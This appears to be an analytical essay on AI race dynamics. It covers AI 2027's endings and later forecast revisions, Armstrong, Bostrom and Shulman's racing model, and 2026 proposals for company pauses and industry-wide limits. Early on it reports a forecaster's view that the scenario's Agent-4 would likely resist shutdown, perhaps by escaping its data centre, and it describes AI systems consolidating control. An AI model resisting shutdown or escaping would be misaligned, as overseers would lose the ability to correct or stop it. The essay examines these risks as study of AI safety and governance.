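The takeoff is better described as a narrow lead that ends in one merged power than as multipolar. OpenBrain leads throughout the race ending, and DeepCent never gets closer than two months. DeepCent-2 matters in 2028 mainly because Agent-5 doesn't yet control China's weapons or data centres and its strategy favours certainty over speed. Two powers exist for about a year after the takeoff, and then Consensus-1 has no rival.

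The slowdown ending is closer to a multipolar takeoff, since the two countries' systems are about level in December 2027. OpenBrain then pulls ahead again because it has more computing power. By February 2028 its systems speed up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. This ending also finishes with Consensus-1 in charge of enforcement, but two parties with separate goals divide the resources. The outcome could count as two powers because the parties' goals differ, or as one because only Consensus-1 can use force.

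### What the authors have revised

Kokotajlo concedes that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a struggle. He now thinks it would probably resist, perhaps by escaping from the data centre. That makes the better ending less likely than it appears in the scenario, because it depends on OpenBrain catching Agent-4 and shutting it down without resistance.

The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025 the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. An update in July 2025 pushed the forecast back by about a year and a half. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

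Forecasts then began to shorten. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported a small change in August, but by then they had better evidence, including estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies.

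The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. A few months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

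The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecast is also more informative about how fast AI will advance than about how many companies will be in the lead. Anthropic could become the single leader if it is accelerating and its rivals aren't, but if they are all accelerating, several companies could reach the same point within weeks of each other.

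The team has also described the agreement it would prefer. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety research. The plan deliberately retains several developers, and companies in more than one country would all advance slowly, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). People would negotiate this deal themselves, while they could still check whether the other side and the AI systems were complying.

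## Racing between near-equal developers, in a model and in 2026

In *AI 2027*, a committee keeps using an AI system it has good reason to distrust because the nearest rival is only two months behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this kind of choice more than a decade earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They asked how much safety developers would give up to finish first, and what makes them give up more.

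In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so their precautions make no difference.

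Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who builds the AI when enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

### Why a small gap is dangerous

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s, and the follower has two options. If it accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so second place is worth s(1 − e). If the follower instead cuts its own safety to just below s − Δ, it finishes first and succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ. Overtaking is better if

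s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which is the same as

s > Δ / e

If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, the follower therefore has a reason to overtake. Going lower would add risk for no benefit, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e, or full safety if the gap Δ is larger than the enmity e.

At an enmity of 1, the follower drops every precaution, and the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead in capability allows. A lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 reduces the chance to 20%.

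| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The model measures the gap between developers relative to the progress a developer gives up by taking every precaution. With a gap of 1, the leader could take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none. The same lead in months could therefore be a large gap if safety is quick to achieve and a tiny one if it takes years.

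### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Capability decides most races when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions, and when μ is near zero, no team takes any precautions.

They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

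| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Each of n such teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has an extra reason to cut safety.

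Either of the other two situations can be the safer one. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, teams are safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own.

Adding teams always increases the risk when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and never reduces it when no team knows even its own. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

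In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The leading companies are less ignorant now because they can compare their models on the same benchmarks. If the 2013 model is right, they have moved from the safest situation to a more dangerous one.

### If more than one team finishes

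The model assumes that one team wins and that its AI determines the outcome. A multipolar takeoff would have several winners, which could raise or lower the chance of disaster.

A team would lose less by coming second if it could still finish and protect its own interests, so enmity would in effect be lower. With a gap of 0.1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.5.

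But the follower's system would also come into use, and the follower takes fewer precautions. In this example its safety level is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the leader. If either system could cause a disaster and they fail independently, the chance that both are safe is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. That is still better than the 10% chance of a safe outcome in the original race, but a third system would reduce the chance further. The calculation is rough, because teams that expected both systems to matter would probably choose different safety levels.

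For the prospect of several winners to make developers more careful, they also have to expect that outcome when they decide how careful to be. A company that believes the first to finish will control the world has a strong reason to act as if enmity were close to 1, even if it is mistaken.

### When racing stops being the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum simplify the decision further, to two countries that each choose between racing and holding back. By their definition, a country is racing when the goal of reaching AGI first drives most of its decisions about AI. They expect racing to involve giving up some safety. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then revise them in three steps.

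| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The last version is a stag hunt, in which each does best by making the same choice as the other.

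The first revision reflects risks that alignment alone would not remove, including misuse and war. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it.

The second revision is especially relevant to near-equal developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very advanced AI might easily defeat today's systems but not a rival only slightly behind it. If AI passes through numbered levels, for example, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

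They conclude from this revision that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since holding back is just as good if the other country holds back. But racing is still better if the other country races, so the slightest suspicion that it will would be a reason to race. The case for holding back depends on the third revision, which assumes that cooperation brings large benefits.

Even then, the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to race. If q is the probability that it races, holding back is worth 5(1 − q) and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, so holding back is better only if q is below two thirds. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the limit would be one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact payoffs, but any payoffs ranked in the same order produce a limit on q.

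They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider this unrealistic, and think racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They also set aside the possibility that a catastrophe would be much worse than a rival's victory. If that made a mutual race worth less than 0, holding back would be best even against a rival certain to race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers for a country that races: it could lose, it could trigger a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third could make winning worthless, since the winner would not control what it had built.

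Aschenbrenner argued for racing on safety grounds, proposing that the United States build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it by slowing down to work on alignment. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model does the same. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that the American government has shown little interest in using a lead to work on alignment. Near-equal developers have a more basic problem because they have very little lead to give up.

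The least cautious developer can also decide the outcome for everyone, even when the others are careful. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41%.

They doubt that the United States and China are already in a race to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Competition between companies is easier to see. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

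### How close the leading developers are

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also Chinese, so the second figure roughly indicates how far behind they are.

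The gap between two models depends a lot on the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on its index of benchmarks. When Epoch's staff graded the models by hand on tasks from their own jobs, Claude averaged 82% and GPT 65%. A company could therefore be level with its rival on public tests but well behind at the research work that would drive a takeoff.

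The companies' reports on automated research are even harder to compare, because they measure different things.

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. OpenAI published capability scores in November, but these don't show how much of its research is led by AI.

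Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded more optimistic a few weeks later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the situation may have changed since October. The two statements are also compatible, because if new ideas keep getting harder to find, AI can do a growing share of the work while progress continues at the same speed.

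All this looks more like simultaneous preparation than simultaneous takeoff. The companies are automating their research at about the same time, and *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading ones think they could be close to finishing. But a takeoff starts at roughly human-level ability, and none of the six recent models Epoch AI tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The evidence of acceleration also comes mainly from one company. METR has estimated Anthropic's speed-up, but no one has published a similar estimate for Google, which saw no change in October.

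If only one company accelerates, the companies won't stay nearly equal for long. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and starts moving twice as fast as its rival. In six months the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes six months' worth, so the lead grows from three months to nine.

### How much safety the current gaps would buy

Dividing a developer's lead by the time full precautions would take converts Amodei's figures into the units of Armstrong and colleagues' model. The table below uses three months for the gap between American companies, nine months for the gap between American and Chinese developers, and an enmity of 1.

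| Time that full precautions would take | Chance of disaster with a 3-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 25% |
| 2 years | 88% | 63% |
| 5 years | 95% | 85% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Few people at one American company would consider another's success as bad as a disaster, so enmity between American companies is probably well below 1. The model also assumes that each extra month of precautions reduces the risk by the same amount.

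The calculation helps explain a disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The United States could get much of the time it needs by using up its lead if Amodei is right, but would need an agreement with China if Lifland is.

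### What one company's pause can achieve

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

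The delay is consistent with the model, in which a leader uses its advantage to be safer instead of going as fast as it can. A company that is a few months ahead can pause for six weeks and still lead, so the pause doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped worrying about competitors. A two-year pause would be much stronger evidence of that.

A pause by one company can delay the first dangerous system only until the next company builds one. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability in weeks 20, 22 and 24. If only the first pauses for six weeks, the second gets there in week 22, so the delay is two weeks. If only the second or third pauses, there is no delay. All three have to pause for a six-week delay.

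The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by even less, a median of two to three days. Rivals are probably not the only reason the effect is so small, since a company that postpones one training run can keep improving the models it already has. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway.

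Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days.

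The total is longer than a single wait because every new model has to wait. It is well short of a year because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These results can't be compared directly with the two to three days for the training delay, because that delay happens once and the forecasters measured it against dangerous capabilities, not superintelligence.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the critical level, so waiting 14 days for each would total only 84 days, even if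 all work stopped during the waits.

A pause can still make the company's own system safer. This would be decisive if that system won the race, and would help somewhat if it ended up as one of several. Better security could also stop a follower from catching up by theft, but six weeks may not be enough to achieve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that most experts placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that a few months of quick fixes were very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. Only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced governments.

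A pause might also persuade others to slow down. In the stag hunt, each side holds back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same, and giving up six weeks is more convincing than a promise. Lifland wants to send a much stronger signal by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate. But a signal works only if outsiders can check it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it kept racing in secret. That is some protection, but a foreign government wouldn't rely on it.

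Another commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unless others do. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the AI and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But Anthropic can't be sure of finishing first if its rivals are only a few months behind. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. That benefit disappears if Anthropic's participation makes everyone hurry and lowers the chance of a good outcome by 7 percentage points, whoever wins. Anthropic's choice therefore depends on how much its presence speeds up the others, which nobody has measured.

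### Limits that apply to every company

OpenAI has proposed that companies slow down together. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that on 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, with a single measure that every company would use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become and put safeguards in place before each step up.

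Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has never seen. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms for each word fragment, the models typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 37%, 40% and more than 45%, respectively. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. GPT-4 was only 0.11 above that level, so companies would need to measure perplexity very precisely for a limit to work.

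Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also objected that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. This training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so companies could stay under the limit while their systems became more dangerous.

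A shared measure also creates a problem that Armstrong and colleagues identified in 2013. Companies need to know each other's capabilities to tell whether everyone is respecting a limit, but in the model this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder. Publishing scores therefore helps if the companies then reach an agreement, but could do harm if they keep racing.

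Limits would probably keep several developers in contention, because the leaders would have to wait at each one while the others caught up. That could make a later takeoff more multipolar, and it would make a broken agreement especially dangerous. If one company broke a limit where all of them were waiting, the gap between them would be close to zero, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team with no advantage takes no precautions. The agreement would need inspectors who could catch a violation early and penalties large enough to deter one.

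Amodei wants to change the law instead of relying on voluntary agreement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under such a law, no American company would have to slow down alone. But the law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so a slowdown longer than the 6 to 12 months Amodei estimates would let them catch up.

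Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would resume development only if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race. Even then, he would want the United States to move as slowly as it could without losing.
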